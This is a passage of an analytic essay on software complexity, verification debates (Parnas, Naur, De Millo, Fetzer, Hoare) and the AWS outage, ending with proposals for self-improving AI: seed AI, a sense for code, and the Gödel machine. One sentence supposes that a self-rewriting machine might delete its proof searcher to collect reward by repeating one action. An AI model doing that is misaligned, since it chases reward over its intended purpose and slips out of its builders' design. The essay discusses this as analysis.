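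Documentation has the same problem. Goedecke thinks one patient person could document a complex system that didn't change, but people documenting a changing system have to work faster than it changes. They also have to discover behaviour that nobody intended, which arises when several default choices combine. The loan program's refusals would be an example.

### The dispute over missile-defence software

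In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was meant to shoot missiles down with weapons in orbit and on the ground. Its software would have to detect an attack, calculate each missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check whether each shot had worked.

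David Parnas, who introduced the principle of information hiding, recalled in *SDI* (1988) that the organisation running the programme asked him in May 1985 to join an advisory panel on computing for $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June. He told The New York Times (1985) that his objections were not ideological, and he had helped develop the battle program for the Navy's A-7 aircraft.

He set out his reasons in eight essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Engineers who build with steel can usually count on small changes having small effects, so they can learn a good deal about the cases in between from a few measurements. In software, changing one digit can change everything the program does. Computer hardware has this problem too, but engineers build most of it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely.

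Missile defence software posed further problems. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, but the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. They could not know which of the system's own computers, sensors and weapons would survive. They also could not work out the largest load the system might face, so they could not be sure it would respond in time.

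The builders of missile-defense software also could not test it realistically before a war, and the war would end before they could correct it. Parnas pointed out that programmers usually make military software reliable by correcting it while people use it. The Navy, for example, flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

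Parnas didn't think his own methods would solve these problems. He had been using them since 1977 to rebuild a Navy program. He and his sponsors expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them. He also found that choosing good modules depends on having built something similar before, and nobody had built a missile defence like this one.

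He did not expect proof to help either. The proofs he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long, and there was no specification to prove this software against. Even if somebody wrote one, nobody could prove that a program meeting it would do what the country needed. He concluded that the builders could never believe "with any confidence" that they had succeeded. That conclusion would hold even if the software happened to work, because it is about what the builders could know.

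John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford and another founder of artificial intelligence research, answered within weeks. His draft *Computing for SDI* (1985) objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the project. But Parnas had not relied on such a law. Even if the builders could have verified any program, they would still have needed a reliable description of the attack.

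According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, others thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped idea too hastily, since the panel's purpose was to explore the problems and try to solve them. The panel went on to meet for 17 days that summer and published its report in December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software would be feasible with technology that people could develop within several years.

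The panel attached a large condition to this. It rejected the contractors' designs, which settled the sensors and weapons first and left the software for later. It judged that these designs required software too sophisticated to test adequately. It wanted the weapons in small groups that could fight with little coordination. It estimated that tight coordination, such as making sure that two weapons never fire at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 percent in some cases and caused many of the difficulties.

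Loosely connected groups would also be easier to test. The panel pointed out that the United States had never tested its own nuclear missiles in a full-scale attack either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect a similar share to hit in a large attack, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel hoped to judge a whole defence in the same way, from tests of its parts and simulated battles.

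The panel agreed with Parnas that software of this size would contain errors, and expected no breakthrough that would make ten million lines of error-free code possible. It wanted software that kept working despite its errors, for example by checking for impossible values as it ran. It also recommended proofs for a few critical modules, such as the code that releases weapons, but thought making those modules simple mattered more.

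Its comparison with missiles relies on failures being independent. Suppose 100 groups each have a 90 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, about 90 will work, and the chance that fewer than 80 do is about one in a thousand. But if they all run the same program, a single mistake about a new kind of decoy could disable all of them. In the extreme case, where the groups always succeed or fail together, there is a 10 percent chance that none works. The panel suggested having several teams write different programs for the same job, but noted that this would be much less useful if the teams tended to make the same mistakes.

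The two sides also had different standards for success. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's aim of making nuclear missiles obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they could still be useful by making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would work. It is much easier to trust a system to stop some missiles than to stop nearly all of them. The United States never deployed the system, so nobody found out how well its software would have worked.

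### Two updates in the wrong order

The sociologist Charles Perrow had developed a similar worry while studying industrial accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow warned that safety devices can add to the danger because they are more parts that can interact.

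An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, fits this description closely. It began in the company's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that updates the internet addresses of the database DynamoDB. Programs look up these addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that matches names to numeric addresses.

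A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and put the plans into effect, so that one copy can fail without stopping the updates. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

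1. One Enactor checks plan 10, finds that it is newer than the last plan, and starts to apply it to DynamoDB's addresses one by one. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans and reaches plan 40.
3. Another Enactor picks up plan 40, quickly applies it everywhere and starts a clean-up process that deletes much older plans.
4. The delayed Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 40 with plan 10. Its check is out of date by now, but it does not repeat it.
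5. The clean-up process deletes plan 10 because it is so old. This removes every numeric address listed under DynamoDB's main name.

Programs that looked up that name found nothing. The deletion also left the records in a state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair them by hand. If AWS had run only one Enactor, no other copy could have overtaken it. AWS ran the extra copies for safety, as in Perrow's warning.

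Engineers would have struggled to find this by imagining the possible orders of events one at a time. If three programs each carry out ten steps, the steps can occur in about 5.6 trillion different orders. Parnas had written that when several computers are at work, a reader has no single sequence to follow.

The engineers identified the DNS records as the cause within 50 minutes and had restored them by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted another twelve hours. The software that manages AWS's rental servers needs to renew an agreement, called a lease, with each physical machine every few minutes, and it relies on DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had run out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers limited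 new requests and restarted some of the managing machines, and by 5:28 a.m. they had renewed the leases.

A backlog then built up in the system that connects new servers to the network. Automatic health checks tested servers that did not yet have working connections and reported failures. This caused other software to take healthy equipment out of service, until engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

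### What better design or proof would have changed

Supporters of simple design can fairly answer that the original fault was a design error. The Enactor should have rechecked its plan's age just before each change, and the clean-up process should have checked whether anything was still using the plan. The design lacked a short rule against deleting a plan that is in use. A tool called a model checker can try every order of events in a small model of a design. A model with two Enactors, one address and a few plans would probably reveal this fault, so AWS's engineers could have known about it.

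Poor management can also look like excessive complexity. *The Software Wars*, an article in The American Scholar by a former lead programmer, describes a 1986 project whose manager tripled the number of programmers and chose a database that did not yet exist for their kind of computer. He calculated that the finished system would fill a customer's hard disk several times over. Nobody responded, and the company eventually cancelled the project. He blames business practice as much as a lack of technical knowledge.

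Design can also prevent many clashes between features. In *The Feature Matrix*, Miller says that Unix's designers avoided the problem of connecting every new feature to all the others. Unix users combine small separate programs, and programmers can write each one without considering the rest. A word processor could borrow much of this approach. The approach is less useful for a rule about which customers may use which features, because that rule has to apply to every feature, and the law or a large customer may require such a rule.

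The lease failure is also harder to blame on a missing check. Suppose the software can renew 100 leases a second and an attempt expires after ten minutes in the queue. The same code that clears a backlog of 50,000 would let most attempts expire in a backlog of 200,000. A proof would reveal the problem only if the specification included the number of machines, the speed of each renewal and the time limit. The builders would also have to know in advance that a failure elsewhere could make so many leases run out together.

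This reply therefore weakens Parnas's argument less than it weakens the others. Good design and proof can remove faults that people can describe, but the builders of a missile defence could not describe the attack, and the builders of a large network cannot list every way its parts might fail. AWS, for example, had designed the system that customers use to open support cases to bypass its account lookup if the lookup failed to respond. During the outage, the support system moved to another region as intended, but the lookup responded with invalid information, and the system locked legitimate customers out for almost three hours.

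## The case that partial and shared understanding is enough

AWS's engineers did not foresee the outage of October 2025, but they ended it within a day, even though probably none of them understood the whole system. Several writers have argued that software usually becomes dependable this way, through people who each know part of it well and through habits such as reviewing, testing and repairing. On their view, builders do not need full understanding, and mostly do not need proof either.

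### What the second compiler team lacked

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the program's text and documents are secondary. He based this view on large projects he knew from his own work or from people directly involved.

In one case, group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. Under a contract between the groups, B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from A's members.

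Group B's programmers worked out how to add the new language features and sent their proposals to group A for review. In several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity, instead of using facilities that were already in the compiler's structure and that the documents discussed at length. A's members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure, and with that help B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without any advice from A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

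A had what Naur called the theory of the program, and B lacked it. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has this theory can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code is as it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. A programmer with the theory of the invented loan program, which refused people after a clerk corrected their address, would have known that the bank cared about people who had really moved, and would have seen that correcting a spelling doesn't mean someone has moved.

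Having a program's theory is different from fully understanding the program. Group A's members may not have been able to predict what their compiler would do with every input, but they knew the reasons for its design well enough to judge a proposed change in moments.

Naur concluded that nobody can write such a theory down completely. To change a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought people recognise these similarities the way they recognise faces, tunes or the taste of a wine, without criteria they could list. A physics student may know that force equals mass times acceleration and still not see that the law covers both a pendulum and a planet. More rules would not solve this, because the student would then need rules for applying those rules, and so on without end.

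He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that a new team cannot revive it from the documents alone. He advised such a team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

B's documents discussed the facilities that B's programmers overlooked, so the compiler case shows that good documents can fail with motivated readers. It doesn't show that no documents could succeed. People learn to recognise faces from photographs, though they cannot state the rules they use. Similarly, a new team could study old changes and the reasons for them, run the program, and gradually form a theory of its own. Naur partly conceded this when he wrote that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He also dismissed published successes of programming methods because nobody had tested the methods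 in controlled experiments, but his own cases weren't controlled experiments either.

Another of his cases is better evidence that partial knowledge can keep software working. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories and adapted it for each customer. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other document that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documents and full guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck because they misunderstood the documents, and the first group could easily correct them. The system still had faults to find, so nobody understood it fully, but the first group understood it well enough to repair it for as long as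 they stayed.

Peng and Wang (2025), in *Code Digital Twin*, describe the same kind of missing knowledge in today's large systems, where design decisions and old compromises often survive only in developers' memories and informal messages. They wrote in October 2025 that language models could not reliably reconstruct this knowledge. They propose extracting the reasons for a design from code reviews and discussions, linking them to the code, and keeping them up to date. Naur would presumably have replied that a new team could read all of this and still miss what matters, as B did. But a language model that has read such records can answer questions, which B's documents could not, and this is closer to what A's members did for B. Repeating Naur's case with such a model would test whether it can also spot a bad proposal as quickly as they did.

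### Proofs without readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that even mathematicians rely on each other more than on formal logic. Their claim about proofs is related to Naur's claim about programs.

A mathematician with a new proof first explains it to colleagues. If they find it interesting and plausible, it goes to referees and then to a wider set of readers, who restate it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Each stage is another chance to find errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted towards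 the American result only when a third group produced a new proof that agreed with it.

De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would read formal proofs of programs. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The proof consists of long chains of simple substitutions and contains no idea that anyone would want to tell a friend. Since nobody reads it, nobody restates it or builds on it, and people can only take it on faith. They also saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over to a program that differed by one line, so programmers would have to start again each time they changed their software.

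Some of De Millo and colleagues' objections do not depend on readers. Somebody has to turn people's informal wishes into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 rates of pay, including different ones for uphill and downhill. Specifications this detailed can be as long as the program, and they change all the time. De Millo and colleagues also feared that people who believe a program cannot fail will leave out its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none.

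De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, rather than perfection. Programmers had used the numerical method Reverse Cuthill-McKee for years because it did better than the older version in tests and in daily use, long before anyone could show why. De Millo and colleagues also hoped that programmers would build more general-purpose components, which many people would use and examine. Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, wrote gratefully in *Letter to the Editor* that their article had explained to him why he should not look for proofs of his programs.

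Dijkstra replied furiously in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* to an earlier version of the paper, which DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had presented at a conference in January 1977. He wrote that everyone knew of proofs that had greatly raised people's confidence in a program, and that scientists in the field did exchange and judge each other's proofs. He said the critics could deny this only by assuming that every such proof was long, ugly and boring. He complained of a suggestion that each line of program needs 66 lines of proof, which is about the ratio in the story of the 300-line program. The critics had pointed out that some simple statements have only impossibly long proofs, and Dijkstra answered that part of a mathematician's job is to find the theorems that have short ones. He considered good formal notation the most concise way to record and share an understanding, and he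 accused the critics of mistaking a love of perfection for a claim to have achieved it.

The two sides had different kinds of proof in mind. Dijkstra's proof of his remainder program is short enough to explain at a blackboard, and anyone who follows it understands the program better. De Millo and colleagues were describing what a machine might produce for a large program, and Dijkstra did not mention a large program with a short proof in his reply. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who wrote a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) about De Millo and colleagues' article, later said that the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering that ignored verification with an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive people supported, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

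Proof assistants have since weakened the argument about readers, because they check every step of a proof, however dull. The argument about specifications is as strong as it was in 1979. Bentley's binary search also counts against De Millo and colleagues, because his short, clear argument had the kind of audience they recommended and the error still lasted for twenty years.

### Fetzer and the physical machine

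The philosopher James Fetzer agreed with De Millo and colleagues that verification could not do what its supporters wanted, but he thought their reasons were wrong. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract structure, and people can prove things about it as they can about numbers. He used "program" to mean something that makes a physical machine do things. Because people can learn how a physical thing behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty, he concluded that a general and completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". For example, a proof that an instruction to add 2 and 2 puts 4 in memory cannot establish that the chip in a particular machine is undamaged.

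Fetzer was attacking Hoare in particular. In 1969 Hoare had called programming an exact science, because people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage in his survey of the dispute, and the MIT mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that the quotation was missing the words "in any given environment". Restoring them makes Hoare's claim more modest, since the environment includes the hardware and the system software. The disagreement remains, because "environment" could mean either the actual machine or a mathematical description of it.

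In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They objected that Fetzer had cited nobody who promised absolute certainty about a program running on hardware. They also disputed his claim that programs in assembly language, which is very close to the processor's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. Fetzer named them "the Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

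Both sides made concessions. Fetzer conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be literally false. He denied having called verification useless, and said he meant only that people should not pursue it in the belief that it can guarantee performance. On the other side, Bevier, Smith and Young described verification as a physical science whose goal is highly accurate prediction. They admitted that a physical AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the difference too small to matter. John Dobson and Brian Randell criticised both sides. They accused supporters of verification of overselling it, and thought Fetzer had taken a proof to explain why a program is correct, when it only provides evidence that it is.

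Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought the defenders had conceded more than they needed to. He saw verification as ordinary applied mathematics, in which people prove a theorem about a mathematical model and trust it in practice to the extent that experience has shown the model to fit. Models of computers fit better than most. He worried more about modelling the world outside the computer, because many faults in working software come from situations that its builders did not anticipate. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling what a user believes and wants.

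Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make a machine's behavior certain, but neither can testing, since a test shows only what one machine did on one occasion. His argument also does not apply to every gap between a proof and a machine. Bentley could have included the 32-bit limit in his model, although he could not have learned from any model whether a particular chip was damaged.

### Hoare's explanation of reliable software

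Eight years after Fetzer's attack, Hoare agreed in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that proof had played only a small direct part in making software reliable. In the 1970s it had seemed reasonable to expect that errors would severely limit the size of programs, because professional programmers were delivering code with roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle upset the whole system. By 1996, however, telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, mostly from wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment.

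Hoare put review first. At each stage of a well-run project, designers must explain to experienced colleagues why they believe their work is correct, and do it again if the colleagues aren't satisfied. He thought people find mistakes more easily in an argument than in code, because each line of an argument depends on at most two earlier lines, while a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

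A program has far too many cases for anyone to test more than a few. Hoare argued that good tests still help because they check the people and methods behind a program as well as the program itself, just as a failed test in a factory leads managers to examine the whole production line. If a team plans very severe tests before writing any code, and the code passes them all the first time, the team's methods are probably sound, so the program probably handles the untested cases correctly too.

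Most programmers correct each error they find and carry on. Hoare compared this to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite, which fails with mosquitoes but seems to work with programs. He suggested that some software errors bite immediately, so programmers soon find them, but that far more hardly ever bite. Customers use even a general-purpose program in very repetitive ways, so once programmers have fixed the errors on the usual paths, new ones appear slowly. Hoare offered this as a conjecture and wanted researchers to check it against the records of real systems.

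Hoare's remaining practices are forms of over-engineering, like building a beam several times stronger than the expected load requires. Programmers reserve more memory than they should need. They write code for exceptional cases that other code should already have caught, which may help explain why normal testing and operation use less than 20 percent of the code in a large system. In defensive programming, each team protects its part against errors in the others. Programs stop waiting for replies that do not arrive in time, and they ignore implausible messages. Some systems run checking programs that look for suspicious records and reset them to safe values. Hoare reported that these programs had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. As a last resort, the system restarts from a recent valid state.

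None of this requires anyone to understand the whole system. A team can defend its module against a bad message without knowing which other module might send one. But the extra code creates problems. When programmers copy code and modify the copy to avoid disturbing the original, they also copy its errors and have to find them again in each version. Programmers told Hoare that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors.

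Hoare based his account on conversations with programmers and managers at companies including IBM and Digital, and did not measure how much each practice contributes. He also thought research on proof had helped indirectly. Programmers now take for granted that they should avoid jumps, hide information inside modules, and have the compiler check that each variable holds the right type of value. Researchers had justified all three ideas partly by showing that they make programs easier to reason about formally.

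*How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, criticizes Hoare for using the word "operator" only once, in the phrase "operator error", and never acknowledging that operators also keep systems running. The AWS outage, in which people had to repair the faulty records by hand, supports this criticism.

### Errors that ordinary use does not reach

Hoare made a rough estimate of how many gentle errors remain in a large, stable system. A typical newly discovered error might recur only once in 5,000 years. If users find 100 such errors a year, the system must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Correcting all 100 every year for a thousand years would remove 100,000 errors and lower the error rate by only about a fifth. Hoare concluded that, after a certain stage, both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving these errors uncorrected.

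This is good advice if all inputs come from people doing their usual work, but an attacker looks for the cases those people never reach. Suppose one in a thousand of the remaining errors is a vulnerability, which makes 500. Ordinary use would trigger one of them about once every ten years, and a company that corrected 100 errors a year would also remove about one vulnerability every ten years. An attacker who finds one can trigger it immediately, as often as they like, on every machine that runs the program. Similarly, almost nobody searches a list of more than a billion entries by accident, but an attacker who can choose the length of a list can make the faulty binary search fail whenever they want.

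Several of Hoare's practices are much weaker against an attacker. A check for plausible messages stops most accidental nonsense, but an attacker can write a harmful message that looks plausible. Restarting a system clears a chance fault, but an attacker can send the same message again. Attackers can also search the large share of code that normal operation never uses, and forgotten copies of code that programmers have corrected elsewhere. Type checking and Java's check on positions in a list hold up better because they apply whatever the input is. Both rule out a whole class of errors, including ones no user has ever encountered.

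Companies can also pay people to attack their own software, which extends shared understanding to some of the cases that customers never reach. But an attacker needs only one serious vulnerability that those people missed. In a blog post that borrows Hoare's title, the computer scientist John Regehr describes an industry stuck releasing software and patching it afterwards while others buy and sell ways to break in. He knows of no better way out than full formal verification of security properties, though he says proofs about real systems remain extraordinarily difficult to produce. Some of those properties would be hard even to state, so De Millo and colleagues' objection about specifications applies to his remedy too.

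## The case that a program able to inspect itself could know its code better than its makers

Naur and Hoare wrote about human readers, who get tired, forget things and change jobs. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered whether a program could read its own code instead. He proposed a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand its own code, change it, and so become better at changing it again.

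Yudkowsky thought people are poor programmers because evolution did not prepare them for it. A person recognises a chair at a glance because a large part of the brain turns light into objects without conscious effort. Programmers have no such sense for code and have to reason out even a sorting program, so he compared them to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. He blamed the lack of this sense for the fragility of programs. An AI's builders could give it a sense for code, which he called a codic modality, and the AI might then beat people at programming before its general intelligence reached the human level.

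### A sense for code

Yudkowsky took his idea of a sense from research on colour vision. A red apple reflects different light at noon and at sunset, yet looks red both times. Measurements under 622 natural conditions showed that daylight varies in three independent ways. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued that people have three kinds of colour receptor because three are just enough to correct for that variation. Natural surfaces vary in about five to seven ways, so the eye misses some real differences between them. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense mainly picks out what stays the same when appearances change.

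His example for code was the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where F(0) is 0, F(1) is 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. To find F(30), a recursive program calls itself to find F(29) and F(28), and each of those calls leads to two more, until the program reaches F(1) and F(0). An iterative program keeps the latest two numbers, adds them, and repeats. The two programs look quite different in both source and compiled code. A sense for code would show them as the same algorithm from two angles, just as people see the same chess pawn however they tilt it.

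But the differences can matter. The recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls to find F(30), while the iterative one does 29 additions. In Java, both programs give the same wrong answer for F(47) if they use 32-bit integers, because the correct value, 2,971,215,073, is too large to fit. A sense that only labelled both programs "Fibonacci" would repeat the mistake of Bentley's readers.

Yudkowsky had already described this kind of mistake in a mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). Someone reading a tic-tac-toe program works through it line by line and, unless the program is very small, loses track of how the lines relate to the whole, then starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a sense for code would take in all of the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. One method he suggested was simulating each line on perhaps a hundred typical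 or special inputs and a thousand random ones.

This method would probably have caught Bentley's error. If the midpoint line receives two positions drawn at random from 0 to 2^31 − 1, their sum exceeds the limit about half the time, so the test can expose the error without building a list of a billion entries. The method would also raise many false alarms, because a line that fails on random inputs may never receive such inputs when the program runs. To tell which alarms are real, the AI would need to know how the rest of the program uses each line.

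Yudkowsky expected the sense to work on only some code, so slower, deliberate reasoning would have to handle the rest. Human sight works well only on the orderly scenes people normally see, and he thought a sense that could analyse every possible program equally well would probably be a design error. He also expected a young seed AI to understand only small parts of itself, with programmers explaining what each part was for.

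### What the program would have that a team lacks

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys other advantages such a program might have, several of which are relevant to how well it could know its own code.

| Claimed advantage over a human team | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Access to all of its own text and running state | Permission to read its own files and memory, and a design that a reader can follow |
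| Speed | Hardware that carries out its reasoning faster than people think |
| Exact memory | Enough storage, and a way to find the right detail when it matters |
| No split between team members | One system that holds all the knowledge, or copies that share the same goals and concepts |
| Experiments on copies of itself | Spare hardware, and tests that reveal harmful changes |

Speed would help most with the volume of code. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on machinery of the same cost. Someone who reads a line a minute, sped up a thousandfold, would finish the 14 million lines that GCC had in 2015 in about ten days without a break. Each year's new lines would take about eight hours, so GCC would no longer grow faster than the reader could read it.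 Speed would help much less with combinations of features. If a reader can just manage to check every combination of 40 features that users can switch on or off, working 1,000 times as fast would allow only about 10 more features.

Extra processors can also help less than expected. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which states that if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, they speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). Suppose a program can analyse its modules in parallel, but 5 percent of the work is combining the results, which must be done in sequence. A thousand processors would then make the whole analysis only about 20 times as fast.

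A program that held the whole system in memory at once might have noticed the storage shortage that Hoare's programmers at Elliott Brothers missed. Sotala also points out that people in a group have their own interests and are tempted to leave shared work to others, whereas copies of one program could all have the same goal. The copies would probably also misunderstand each other less often. But dividing the reading among many copies splits up the knowledge again, so they have to tell each other what they find.

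Sotala imagined a program that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, changes each one differently, tests them all for a long time and deletes those that did not improve. Human builders can run copies of their software too, so the program's advantage would mainly be designing the changes and interpreting the results faster. A change may still do harm that appears only after the tests have ended.

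A program's access to its own code and state may help it less than it seems. Sotala also discusses uploads, hypothetical software copies of people's brains. An upload could read the state of every simulated neuron and still not know how it thinks, if neuroscientists had not worked that out. A neural network that read its own weights could be in much the same position. Sotala warns that many of the advantages assume a mind that is easy to understand and modify. Builders could design an AI that way, as Dijkstra and Wirth recommended for other software, but then the builders would understand it better too.

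### The Gödel machine

A program could also try to prove in advance what a change to itself would do. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that changes itself only when it has such a proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. LessWrong, a discussion website, calls the design a rigorous specification for a seed AI. It works like this:

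1. The makers load a computer with a program for its main task, which can be quite a poor one, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it.
2. They add axioms, statements that the machine takes as true. These describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the makers know about the environment, the machine's own starting software, and its goal, such as earning as much reward as possible over its lifetime.
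3. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites of the software.
4. It looks for a proof that switching to a proposed rewrite at a certain time would serve the goal better than leaving the software as it is.
5. When it finds one, it checks that there is still time to make the switch, then hands control to the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

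A program can reproduce its own text in full. This may seem impossible, because a full description of the program inside itself would have to contain another description, and so on forever. The trick that avoids this problem also works in English: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who obeys this instruction prints all of it, including the quoted part.

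The proof in step 4 must show that switching now is better than leaving the software as it is. Leaving it as it is includes continuing to search, so switching must also be better than waiting for any rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, though this means only that it is the best choice given the axioms and the current searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate how much reward each choice would bring. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

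The proof search could take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher can give shorter proof-writing programs more time than longer ones. If there are 50 possible instructions, each extra instruction cuts a program's share of the time by a factor of 50. A program of 20 instructions might not run until after about 50^20, or 10^34, steps, which would take about 300 million years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proved that the search is efficient in a sense that ignores constant factors, including this wait. He expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would have to find the first improvement with the original one. Including useful theorems among the starting axioms could shorten the wait.

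The machine also has to ignore real improvements if it cannot prove that they help. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system of this kind leaves some true statements unproved, and Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty for a program that relies on its own future proofs. The machine also cannot directly read some of its own running state. For example, the counter that marks the current instruction changes many times while the machine is reading it. The machine can sometimes, but not always, work out such a value from its code. Schmidhuber also accepted that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have to reason about probabilities.

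A Gödel machine would verify its rewrites but would not need to understand them in Naur's sense. It has to prove only that one program serves the goal better than another, and the proof could be as long and dull as those that De Millo and colleagues imagined. It might even delete its proof searcher if, for instance, it earned all its reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are better.

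### Hall's objections

Hall argued against the sense for code in the Foresight Institute essay *Singularity and the codic cortex*. He had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and could now write in a few lines what had once filled a box of cards. He said people had become much better programmers by inventing new languages and ideas, with the same brains, and he had seen no argument that changing the brain would work better.

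Yudkowsky had already drawn a distinction in his paper that partly answers this. Human knowledge grows, but the brains that add to it stay about the same. When a seed AI improves itself, the system making the improvements also gets better, and may then notice improvements it could not see before. However, he conceded that human programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages and that nobody knew when the process would begin to sustain itself. He had not shown that self-improvement would be faster than human learning.

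Hall also called programming about the hardest thing that people do, and doubted that a special organ for it could be much better at it than the whole mind is at everything else. He cited researchers who tried until the early 1980s to build programs that turned ordinary specifications into code. One participant said they failed because understanding English specifications required general intelligence. Language models can now write programs from English requests, so this evidence is out of date. Hall also expected that people would have to discover how programming works before they could build an AI that did it, but the models learned it largely from examples.

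However, the success of language models supports another of Hall's objections. He pointed out that the average person knows nothing about how a mind works, and that a human-level AI would not have to know any more. A model that learned programming from examples can be good at it without special knowledge of its own weights.

Hall's point about bookkeeping is harder to answer. Computers are much faster than people at detailed, routine work such as adding columns of numbers, and a lot of low-level programming is like this, but he saw no reason why the advantage should extend to inventing new concepts or understanding what the program deals with. A very fast reader can find every line of a payroll program that uses the overtime rule, but may not be able to tell from the code why the company has that rule.

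### Why code is hard to see

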